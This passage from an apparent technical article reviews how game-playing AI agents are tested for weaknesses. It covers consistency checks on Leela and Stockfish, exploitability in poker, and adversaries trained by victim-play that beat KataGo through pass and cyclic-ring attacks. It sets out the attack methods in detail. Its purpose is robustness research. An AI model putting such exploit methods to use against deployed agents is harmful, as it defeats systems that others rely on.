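The first check uses forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value of the game, so Leela's evaluation should be the same before and after. The second check uses the move Leela recommends, which also should not change the evaluation if it is the best move. This check is slightly less strict, because a sound estimate can become more certain as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimate this legitimate change at around 1/N, where N is the number of single moves left in the game.

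The third check swaps White's and Black's setups and switches whose turn it is. The fourth check rotates or reflects the board. This is valid only when there are no pawns or castling rights, since pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started.

For the first three checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the fourth check they generated 200,000 artificial ones, in which both sides have the same four pieces. They compared each artificial position with seven transformed copies and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. Leela used 400 visits per position and gave evaluations between −1 and +1.

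| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | none |

Small differences aren't alarming, because a slightly different search will give a slightly different number. An evaluation of 0.3 reflects uncertainty about a position whose game value can only be −1, 0 or 1. The large differences are real mistakes, but they are rare. They occur in about 180 of the 200,000 artificial positions (0.09%) and about 120 of the 400,000 positions from games (0.03%). Large differences were also more likely to appear in the first row, because it records the worst of several comparisons.

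Leela was most consistent when the sides were swapped, with no difference above 0.75. This is probably because AlphaZero's design presents the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network receives nearly the same input for both positions. But the recommended-move check found about 40 differences above 0.75 in positions from the same database, so an agent that passes one check perfectly can still make mistakes that another check finds.

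In one position from a master game, Leela recommended moving a black rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black no chance, because the rook move lets White go for mate. The second evaluation is clearly better, so the recommended move is a blunder.

Most of the other failures are mistakes in evaluation, which don't always lead to bad moves. For example, Leela's evaluation of who is winning may change after a forced move, but that move can't be an error because the player had no choice. The mistaken evaluation matters earlier in the game, when Leela chooses whether to enter that position. These percentages are therefore not error rates like those from tablebases.

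### More search, and a better way to look

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search.

| Visits | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Searching with 100 visits removes most of the large disagreements. After that, progress is slower. An eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits cuts the number of disagreements above 0.05 to a third and the number above 0.25 to between a sixth and a seventh. At this rate, halving the number above 0.05 takes nearly four times as much search, and halving the number above 0.25 takes about twice as much.

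The table may overstate the benefit of extra search. The search before the recommended move spends most of its visits on positions after that move, so the two searches examine many of the same positions. If White's refutation is too deep for either search to find, the evaluations agree and the check misses the mistake.

Picking positions at random is also inefficient for finding rare failures. For the rotation check, Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was turned by 180 degrees. It then created new boards by pairing high-scoring ones, exchanging some of their pieces and making small random changes, such as moving a piece to an empty square. After at most 20 rounds, it started again with new random boards, until it had examined 50,000 boards.

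With 1,600 visits, 0.01% of random boards (about 5 in 50,000) gave a difference above 0.75. Three runs of the genetic algorithm gave 0.09%, 0.2% and 0.08%, or roughly 40 to 100 boards each. Many of these may be variants of the same few failures, because the algorithm builds new boards out of old ones. Still, the failure rate on random positions is a poor guide to how many failures a targeted search can find.

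### Are the disagreements bugs?

Stockfish also fails these checks. Fluri and colleagues gave it enough search to score about 50% against Leela. They tested one version with a neural network and an older one with rules written by chess experts. In the rotation check, the network version's ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of positions, and the older version's did in 0.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Leela's because Stockfish rates a position as completely won much sooner, which makes the differences larger.

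Two equally strong programs can differ in consistency. The older version needed to search about 4.1 million positions per move to match Leela's strength, while the network version needed 81,000. When Fluri and colleagues limited the older version to 81,000, its share of failures in the rotation check rose to 6.9%. Its consistency therefore seems to come from its larger search rather than better rules.

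*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) examined why Stockfish contradicts itself. It followed up a 2023 article by Manuel Méndez and colleagues, who had found many contradictions when Stockfish searched to a depth of 10, or ten single moves ahead. Martin and colleagues got nearly the same results under the same conditions. But all four titled players they interviewed, two of them grandmasters, said that a depth of 10 was too shallow for any purpose.

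They then tested 21,000 positions from Lichess games at a depth of 20. In one of the symmetry checks, hardly any pairs differed by more than 0.3 pawns. Depth alone didn't explain the improvement, because deeper search made disagreements between swapped sides more common on the original set of positions, which included random ones and mating puzzles.

At low depth, the differences come mostly from the order in which Stockfish examines moves. It skips moves that can't beat the best one found so far, so the order affects which moves it skips. At the start of a search, it has no earlier results to guide it and takes moves in the order its code generates them. Reflecting the board changes this order, and so changes which parts of the tree Stockfish examines. Martin and colleagues changed the code so that both boards used matching orders. At depth 10, this removed 95% of the differences in random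 positions and about two thirds of those in Lichess positions. At depth 20, it completely removed only 10% and 5% respectively, though about half of the differences became negligible.

Two different values for equivalent positions can't both be right, so such contradictions count against a program when we measure its accuracy at a given depth. In 0.4% of the Lichess positions, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the other. Martin and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are "a feature, not a bug", which is reasonable for the people who maintain Stockfish, since the code works as intended and a fix would slow it down.

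They also report that the contradictions disappear in every position once the search is deep enough. They observed this in a sample of 200 realistic positions, searching each for up to 15 minutes, but did not prove it. The explanation from move order doesn't apply directly to Leela, whose policy network determines where it searches first.

### Choosing pairs that really are equal

A check can only prove a mistake if the two positions have the same value. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on six large language models in *Beyond Accuracy*. Some of their pairs may not meet this condition, because reflecting a chessboard from left to right puts the kings on the wrong file for castling. In 349 of the 500 reflected pairs, at least one side could still castle in the original but not in the copy. They kept only pairs that Stockfish scored about equally, so the test depends on the accuracy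 of Stockfish's scores.

On rotated pawnless boards, even the most consistent language model gave scores within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often called legal rotated positions illegal. These were general-purpose models from 2025, asked to evaluate positions without a chess program, so the result isn't evidence about agents like Leela. Averaging only the pairs that received two ordinary scores can mislead readers, because it left out most of the failures and, for one model, covered only 32 of the 500 pairs.

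Symmetry can also help to correct an agent. After finding large value errors in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four agents, Grupen and colleagues changed the training to target contradictory evaluations of symmetric positions. For each self-play position, their program makes rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies. It finds the copy whose evaluation differs most from the original's and adds it to the training data. The agent also chooses some of its self-play moves by comparing the value network's estimates of the positions one move ahead.

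On the collected set of badly judged positions, the average squared error against the true values, which can be at most 4, fell from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four and from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe on a 4 by 4 board. This is evidence that reducing contradictions can make an agent more accurate as well as more consistent. These figures combine the effects of the two changes, but in ordinary tic-tac-toe each change reduced errors on its own.

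### Adding stones that shouldn't matter

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change its value either, but this check would reveal little about KataGo's priors. Wang and colleagues mention that, by default, KataGo averages its policy network's output over these versions of the board. So it gives matching priors for all of them, whether the priors are right or wrong.

Lan and colleagues instead paired a position from a recorded game with the same position plus one or two irrelevant stones, usually deep inside territory that one player already controls. In the one-stone version, one player adds a stone and the other passes, so the same player is still to move. In the two-stone version, each player adds one stone.

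Unlike a rotation, an added stone can change a position's value, for example by helping a nearby group to live. Lan and colleagues therefore checked each pair of original and altered positions with a second program, the examiner, which was KataGo with its 40-block network and 800 visits. The examiner's win probabilities for the two positions had to be within 10 percentage points of each other. In the two-stone version, they also tested each stone separately, requiring that playing it change the win probability by no more than 10 points compared with passing.

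The examiner might miss the same move as the agent under test. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues gave the examiner the best move from the original position as a hint. The examiner evaluated the altered position twice, once normally and once after the suggested move, and they used the higher result. This result could reflect a good move even if the extra stones had kept the examiner's search from finding it. With the hint, the method can find mistakes even when the examiner and the agent are the same program.

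Lan and colleagues looked for two kinds of failure:

- In a value failure, the agent's win probability for the original position is within 15 percentage points of the examiner's, but its figure for the altered position is off by at least 50.
- In a move failure, the agent plays a sound move in the original position but a move that costs at least 50 percentage points in the altered one. The original move must still be good after the change, and the new move must have been bad before it.

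The last condition makes the mistakes easier for people to recognise, because they can compare the same two moves on both boards.

### Searching 600,000 altered positions

An average game yielded about 600,000 altered positions. Running the examiner on all of them would have taken too long, so Lan and colleagues used two shortcuts.

The program worked backwards from the end of each game. If a stone at a given point on the board would matter late in the game, it would usually have mattered earlier too, when the area around it was less settled. So once the program found that a stone mattered, it didn't need to run the full check on that stone for earlier positions.

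The other shortcut follows from the thresholds. In a value failure, the agent's estimate for the altered position differs from the examiner's by at least 50 points, while the examiner's estimates for the original and altered positions differ by at most 10. The agent's estimate for the altered position must therefore differ by at least 40 points from the examiner's estimate for the original, which is already known. One quick run of the agent can test this, and the test ruled out more than 99% of the candidates. The whole method was usually over 100 times faster than checking everything.

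### How often the stones worked

Lan and colleagues first tested the networks of four Go programs, without search, on 99 games played by AlphaGo programs and human professionals. They counted a game as a success for the method if the agent failed in at least one altered position from that game.

| Program | Value failure, one stone | Value failure, up to two | Move failure, one stone | Move failure, up to two |
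|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

These success rates measure the share of games in which the search found at least one failure, not the share of positions the network gets wrong. Suppose a network fails in only one altered position in 100,000, and its failures are independent. A search through 600,000 altered positions per game would find about six failures per game on average, and at least one in over 99.7% of games. High success rates are therefore compatible with a network that handles nearly all altered positions correctly.

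Success also depended on the type of game, and was lowest in the games where AlphaGo Master beat human champions. Lan and colleagues suspected that success is harder in one-sided games because a player who is far ahead can make a poor move and stay ahead. They tested this by having KataGo play a much weaker version of itself. When the weaker side had only five visits per move, adding a single stone produced no move failures in any of the 20 games.

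They then gave KataGo some search and tested it on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero.

| KataGo's visits | Value failure, up to two stones | Move failure, one stone | Move failure, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate of losing moves at 50 visits, but the detailed results give 58% (11 of 19 games) for value failures and 68% (13 of 19) for losing moves. With so few games, the true rate of losing moves could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 87%.

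A search of only five visits didn't help KataGo. One stone was enough to produce a move failure in every game, which was more often than without search. Between 25 and 50 visits, the method succeeded much less often, especially with a single stone.

Lan and colleagues also tested NoGo, a game with Go stones in which captures are illegal and a player who can't move loses. They tested the network of an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 by 9 board and confirmed its mistakes with a traditional search program, which had lost all 1,000 of its games against the agent. In 10 of 20 self-play games, adding stones made the network choose a losing move that the weaker program could identify as a mistake.

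### Can we trust the examiner?

The examiner's win probabilities are only estimates. If it wrongly judges an added stone to be irrelevant, the agent may be right to change its move, and the method reports a mistake that isn't there. If the examiner misjudges a position in the same way as the agent, even with the hint, the method misses a real mistake. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a rotated chessboard, where the rules guarantee that the values are equal.

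To check the examiner, Lan and colleagues showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players, ranging from average club strength to strong amateur. The players quickly agreed that the added stones made no difference in 90% of the examples, and they agreed about the rest after more thought and discussion. Probably few of the reported failures, then, come from added stones that mattered.

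The players also judged the moves. They recognised every bad move as losing when the agent had used no search, but only 70% when it had used search, because search had already removed the most obvious blunders. Seeing the agent's original move next to the new one helped them, so the results show that amateurs can often confirm such a mistake, but not that they would have found the right move themselves in a game.

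Fifty visits is very few for KataGo, which used 1,600 in its test matches. Lan and colleagues note that other programs have played at superhuman level with about 50, so the result isn't trivial. They show one example with 100 visits but give no success rates for more than 50 visits, and the rate falls so steeply between 25 and 50 that extrapolating is risky. The method also becomes less reliable as the agent searches more, because an agent with 800 visits would be as strong as the program checking it.

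### Would these positions ever arise?

Lan and colleagues found that KataGo's network relies heavily on the most recent move, so some of its mistakes come from the order of the moves rather than the stones on the board. In the position where KataGo failed to kill a large white group, for example, the network found the right move when the move history placed White's last real move after the added stones. Averaging the priors over two versions of the move history reduced move failures without search from 84% to 58% of games with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

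Wang and colleagues object that the altered history given to KataGo's network is unrealistic, because in it KataGo has just chosen a pointless move, which it would hardly ever do. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The objection doesn't weaken the results for legal positions. The rules allow both players to waste a move, so the altered positions are legal and an expert would have to play them correctly. But most of these positions are probably not opponent-reachable, because KataGo would have to help create them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could find positions KataGo plays badly but had no systematic way to lead it there in a game.

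## How is the most damaging opponent found?

Testers can search for a best response, the strategy that does best against one fixed agent. In doing so, they look for the agent's weaknesses and for ways to reach them at the same time. A best response plays whole games from the normal start, so an opponent can reach any weakness it exploits.

### Best response and exploitability

Let u(A, B) be agent A's average result against opponent B, and let v be the game value for the side A is playing. Then

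exploitability of A = v − min u(A, B),

where the minimum runs over all possible opponents B. The opponent that produces the minimum is the best response.

Take an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

| Opponent | Agent wins | Agent loses | Agent's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
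| Random | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |

An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of the last three rows, so no opponent can do better than one who always plays paper. The agent's exploitability is 0.25, though the agent breaks even against a random opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, and one who always picks rock has the worst possible score, 1. Yet the two win equally often when they play each other. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Approximate Exploitability* to explain why an opponent with a near-perfect strategy may fail to exploit a weak agent.

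When the two sides of a game differ, exploitability is usually averaged over both. The game's value for one side is the negative of its value for the other, so the two values cancel out. The average is therefore half the total that two best responses win, one against the agent on each side, and we can calculate it without knowing who should win the game.

In Go with a komi of 7.5, an agent that always plays the same move in the same position has an exploitability of either 0 or 1. One colour has a forced win. When the agent plays the other colour, a perfect opponent would beat it whatever it did, so its mistakes don't add to its exploitability. When it plays the winning colour, it either beats every opponent or loses to at least one sequence of moves. A best response can repeat that sequence in every game, so the agent scores −1 instead of the +1 it would get from perfect play. Averaged over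 the two colours, this loss of 2 gives an exploitability of 1. If the agent's play involves chance, values between 0 and 1 are possible.

Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is obviously better than a program that always resigns on its first move, but both have an exploitability of 1. They suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. Another option is measuring how much search the agent needs before an attack stops working. Both measures depend on the attacker's method as well as on the agent, so a better method can make the same agent look weaker.

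### An exact answer in limit poker

Exploitability suits poker better, because players win or lose different amounts and good players randomise. In games with hidden information, such as poker, "playing well from every position" can become meaningless.

In Kuhn poker, a game with only a jack, a queen and a king, each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Suppose you hold the queen and your opponent bets another chip. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips if your opponent has the jack and loses 2 if they have the king. If they always bet with the king and half the time with the jack, the king is twice as likely, and calling loses only 2/3 of a chip on average, so it is better than folding. If they never bet with the jack, calling loses 2 chips and folding is better.

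Your card and the bets are the same in both cases, but the right move depends on how your opponent plays. For this reason, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) notes that a strong solution isn't well defined for such games. Exploitability from the start of the game is still well defined.

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and about 3.2 × 10^14 decision points. Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy for it by repeated self-play, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. They then calculated its exploitability exactly. The calculation is like working backwards through a chess ending, except that the most damaging opponent can't see the other player's cards. At each decision, the opponent must choose the action with the best average result over all the hands that player might hold, with each hand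 weighted by the probability that the strategy would have led to the same play with it.

The exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). As dealer, the strategy wins at least 87.7 thousandths per hand on average against any opponent. As the other player, it loses at most 89.7 on average against any dealer. The two best responses therefore win 89.7 − 87.7 = 2.0 in total, and the game value cancels out in the subtraction. Half of this total is the exploitability, apart from rounding.

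A weakness this small would be hard to distinguish from luck. Bowling and colleagues consider a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A perfect exploiter would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds in that time, but the standard deviation is about 39,000, so the exploiter would have a 6% chance of finishing behind. The researchers therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved".

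### A lower limit for no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips, so the version used in computer competitions has more than 10^160 decision points. Nobody can calculate a best response in a game of this size. But any legal strategy that wins money from an agent gives a lower limit on its exploitability, since the best response must win at least as much.

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces a simple attacker called local best response. It has access to the agent's strategy, and after every action the agent takes, it updates the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the agent could hold. Before each of its own actions, it calculates how often the agent would fold and how often its own hand would win if the agent didn't fold. It looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again.

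For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker considers betting 10. The agent would fold 60% of its possible hands, and the attacker would beat the rest only 20% of the time. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips.

If the attacker would beat half of the hands that fold, it wins the pot 38% of the time by checking, for an average of 3.8 chips, so the attacker bluffs.

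Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition and a fifth that distinguishes every possible hand but plans for only a few bet sizes. The table shows how much the attacker won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Attacker only folds or calls | 56 bet sizes, from round 1 | 56 bet sizes, from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
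| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Program with every hand | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs would have lost less to this attacker by folding every hand, which loses only 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 thousandths per hand separated the top three. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match but lost more to the attacker than Act1 did. Most of the losses to the attacker came from the way the competition programs group similar hands and treat them as identical.

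The table also shows how much the result depends on the attacker. Against Hyperborean 2013, the attacker won eight times as much when it could not bet until the third round, because otherwise it bet too much too early.

The program that distinguishes every hand shows most clearly why a failed attack is weak evidence of strength. When the simple attacker could use only the bet sizes the program had planned for, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A full best response with the same restriction would have won 90. With other bet sizes, the simple attacker won 2,403, about three times what the program would have lost by folding every hand.

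### Training an opponent by reinforcement learning

Local best response relies on an assumption about how poker hands continue, which Timbers and colleagues replaced with learning. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem that the attacker can learn to solve by reinforcement learning. Their attacker combines neural networks with tree search, as AlphaZero does. In games with hidden cards, its search samples the agent's possible hands with the exact probabilities implied by the agent's strategy. Later papers call the method ISMCTS-BR.

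The first tests of this method used small games where the most an opponent can win is already known. In Leduc poker, which has six cards, the attacker won 93% of that maximum against an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, while a near-perfect strategy won only 30%. This confirms that a match against an excellent player can greatly understate an agent's exploitability, as rock-paper-scissors suggests.

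In a version of no-limit hold'em with four possible actions, neither attacker was always better. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99% of the possible winnings and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and local best response found 99%, because this player exactly matches the assumption behind local best response.

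Timbers and colleagues then attacked AlphaZero-style agents that they had trained themselves. In Go, the attacker learned to win almost every game no matter how much search the agent used, although it took longer to learn against agents that searched more. It exploited the scoring rules by playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, and the attacker won on the computer's count. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted a win for the agent.

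The agent's network gave passing such a low prior that the search hardly explored it until the end of the game. The value network then wrongly rated the position after the pass as a certain win. In one example, further search lowered this estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but passing already had so many visits that the agent chose it anyway. This is an error under the rules of the test, but it doesn't show that the agent would misjudge a fight between groups of stones.

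In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the agent but found no way to beat versions trained for at least twice as long. These later versions were far from perfect, since even with search the final agent couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5, a reduced-strength setting. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed against the later versions because it started from a random network and never won a game, so it had no successes to learn from.

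The chess result shows why failing to find an exploit is weak evidence of safety. An attack proves only that the agent's exploitability is at least what the attacker won, so a failed attack proves only that it is at least zero, which is true of every agent. A failed attack is stronger evidence if the same attacker has found known weaknesses in similar agents, as this one did in small poker games. But the chess attacker had no comparable record against strong chess programs, and it missed weaknesses that a stronger version of Stockfish could exploit.

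### Searching for bad starting situations

We can also keep the opponents fixed and look for starting situations that an agent handles badly. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They tested it on TiZero, an agent trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football.

A starting situation consists of the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell, it stores the worst situation found so far with each of 51 reference players, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. It repeatedly picks a stored situation, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and measures TiZero's regret:

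regret = (reference player's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself).

A result is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither team scores within 128 time steps. For example, if the reference player scores from a situation where neither team scores when TiZero plays itself, the regret is 1. MADRID averages four attempts and replaces the stored situation if the new one has higher regret. Each cell has its own record, so the search can't fill its collection with variations of one weakness.

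In random situations, TiZero was stronger than all the reference players. But in about 90% of the situations that MADRID collected, a nominally weaker reference player did better than TiZero, and the reference players scored in roughly 70%. MADRID selected situations in which TiZero plays badly, so these figures don't measure how often it does so in general. They may also be somewhat too high, because luck affects the simulated football, and a search that keeps the highest of many four-game averages will keep some that were high by luck.

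The recordings are more informative. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also shot from narrow angles when a team-mate was better placed. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk past three of them and score.

Like Lan and colleagues' work on altered Go positions, MADRID doesn't show that an opponent could bring about these situations in a match. But some of the weaknesses probably don't depend on a special starting position, since any opponent can try running slowly.

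### Has anyone tested Ataraxos this way?

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the other player can't see. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to play it at a superhuman level. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a one in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn.

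The series was also a modest test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could reuse any weakness he found. He had three weeks to prepare between games and earned $100 for each win. Many matches lack these conditions. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 online games against people who didn't know they were playing a program and so had no reason to look for its weaknesses.

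Niemeijer had more practice in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player. He lost to the network without search by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. He then played another 50 games against the version with search, which used the same starting arrangements, and lost by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. Any serious weakness he found in the first series didn't help him enough to win the second.

Sokota and colleagues report no exploitability figure for Ataraxos and no match against an opponent trained to beat it. They mention that versions whose play became predictable too early in training were often easy to exploit, which is a reason to test the final agent too. A person also has little chance to discover an unusual strategy in twenty games, whereas Ataraxos learned from 163 million.

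The existing attackers won't work on Stratego without changes. Local best response and the method of Timbers and colleagues both need the exact probability of each set of cards or pieces the agent may be hiding. Computing these probabilities is easy for 1,326 poker hands but impossible for more than 10^33 arrangements of Stratego pieces. An attacker could instead estimate the hidden pieces with a neural network, as Ataraxos does, or learn without search. The code is public and Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, so outside researchers could afford to try.

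## How did weak opponents beat KataGo at Go?

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries to find weaknesses in KataGo. Both can beat KataGo, although they lose to amateurs. The first gets KataGo to pass too early, and it works only when KataGo uses almost no search. The second captures a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won 97.3% of its games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to beat any human.

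### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, called the victim, and learns only from its own moves. If it also learned from KataGo's moves, as in self-play, it would learn to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

The adversary also needs a different kind of tree search. An AlphaZero-style agent uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary plays nothing like KataGo, so its search uses KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. If that network gives one reply a prior of 0.7 and another 0.3, the search follows the first with 70% probability and the second with 30% each time it reaches the position. On the adversary's own turns, the search picks moves by the usual rule.

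This models KataGo well when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it plays with search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search for every predicted reply. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take almost 2.5 million visits, so the main results come from the version without this search.

The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

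The adversary's own network starts with random weights and is small, using about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position. At first the adversary loses almost every game, the problem that stopped the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues. Wang and colleagues overcame this partly by reusing KataGo's training code, which also teaches the network to predict things like who will own each point at the end of the game, so the adversary can learn something even from a loss.

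Training also used a curriculum, in which the adversary starts against an early, weak KataGo network and moves on to a stronger one once it wins more than half its games. The second adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 used increasingly strong networks without search. The other 17 used the strongest network and raised its search from 2 visits to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

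The table gives the cost of training in days of work for one V100, a type of graphics processor.

| Agent | V100 days | Share of KataGo's computation | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adversary | 20 | 0.13% | 92,000 |
| Second adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1 million |
| KataGo | at least 15,881 | – | 57 million |

In training, the second adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo did. Its computation was a larger fraction of KataGo's because its later opponents searched so much on every move.

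### The pass attack

The first adversary exploits the scoring rules, as the Go attacker of Timbers and colleagues did. It secures one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest. KataGo surrounds the scattered stones and controls most of the board, but it passes, and the adversary passes too. KataGo loses because it gets nothing for the empty points in areas that still contain enemy stones, while the adversary gets the points in its corner.

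The scoring rules automatically removed dead stones only when they were enclosed by groups that the opponent couldn't capture even if the groups' owner always passed. KataGo stopped playing before its groups were that secure.

Against KataGo's strongest network at the time, playing without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. In another 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's final move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was about to lose by 86.

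The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so the scoring isn't too hard for a neural network to learn. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network gets the scoring wrong because the games look so different from its self-play games.

An untrained program can sometimes beat KataGo this way too. One that chose random legal moves won every game against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, which again played without search.

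A little search is enough to stop the pass attack. With 32 or more visits per move, KataGo could not be beaten by either version of the adversary. With 8 visits, it lost 15% of its games to the version whose search took less compute and 88% to the version that also simulated KataGo's search.

### Did the scoring rules make the attack meaningless?

Lan and colleagues objected that people don't normally decide a game of Go this way. They think the Tromp-Taylor rules should usually apply only after the players have captured all the dead stones. They argue that KataGo wins these games by any realistic judgement.

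Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo loses under rules it trained on. Its network takes the rules as an input, so it could have learned to play differently under each set. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that this exact set made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 20% counting sets with only minor differences. The researchers had also turned off optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier to suit human opponents.

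As in the Go games of Timbers and colleagues, the pass is a real error under the rules of the test, because KataGo could have won by capturing the scattered stones first. But the error is little evidence of how well KataGo judges fights between groups, and it would not harm people who play KataGo under human rules.

To see whether KataGo had other weaknesses, Wang and colleagues blocked this one by letting KataGo pass only when every remaining legal move was inside its own completely secure territory. The patched version was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The researchers then trained the second adversary from scratch.

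### The cyclic attack, move by move

The second adversary wins by capturing stones during the game, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone counts dead stones at the end.

The attack targets a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring around a few of the adversary's own. The inner stones look dead because they are surrounded, but they are dead only as long as the ring is alive. If the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside and fills all its liberties, it captures the whole ring and the inner stones are safe.

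Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, analysed a typical game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, playing White, began with poor moves, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90% before move 10. A strong human player would also have had a large advantage in that position.

On move 20, White started to build a square block of four stones in one quarter of the board, which is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it does not answer White's moves there.

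From move 74, White used the "dead" block to set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones formed a ring around the block while White gradually closed in from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves simple enough that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found them. KataGo played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 the ring could no longer escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance of recovering.

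For most of a game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

The attack doesn't always succeed. In each of ten games that the adversary lost, it had gotten KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape. One reason is that the adversary predicts KataGo's replies without search, so it may wrongly predict that KataGo will leave the ring undefended for another turn. In the other six games, KataGo broke out, often with ordinary moves that it might have played anyway.

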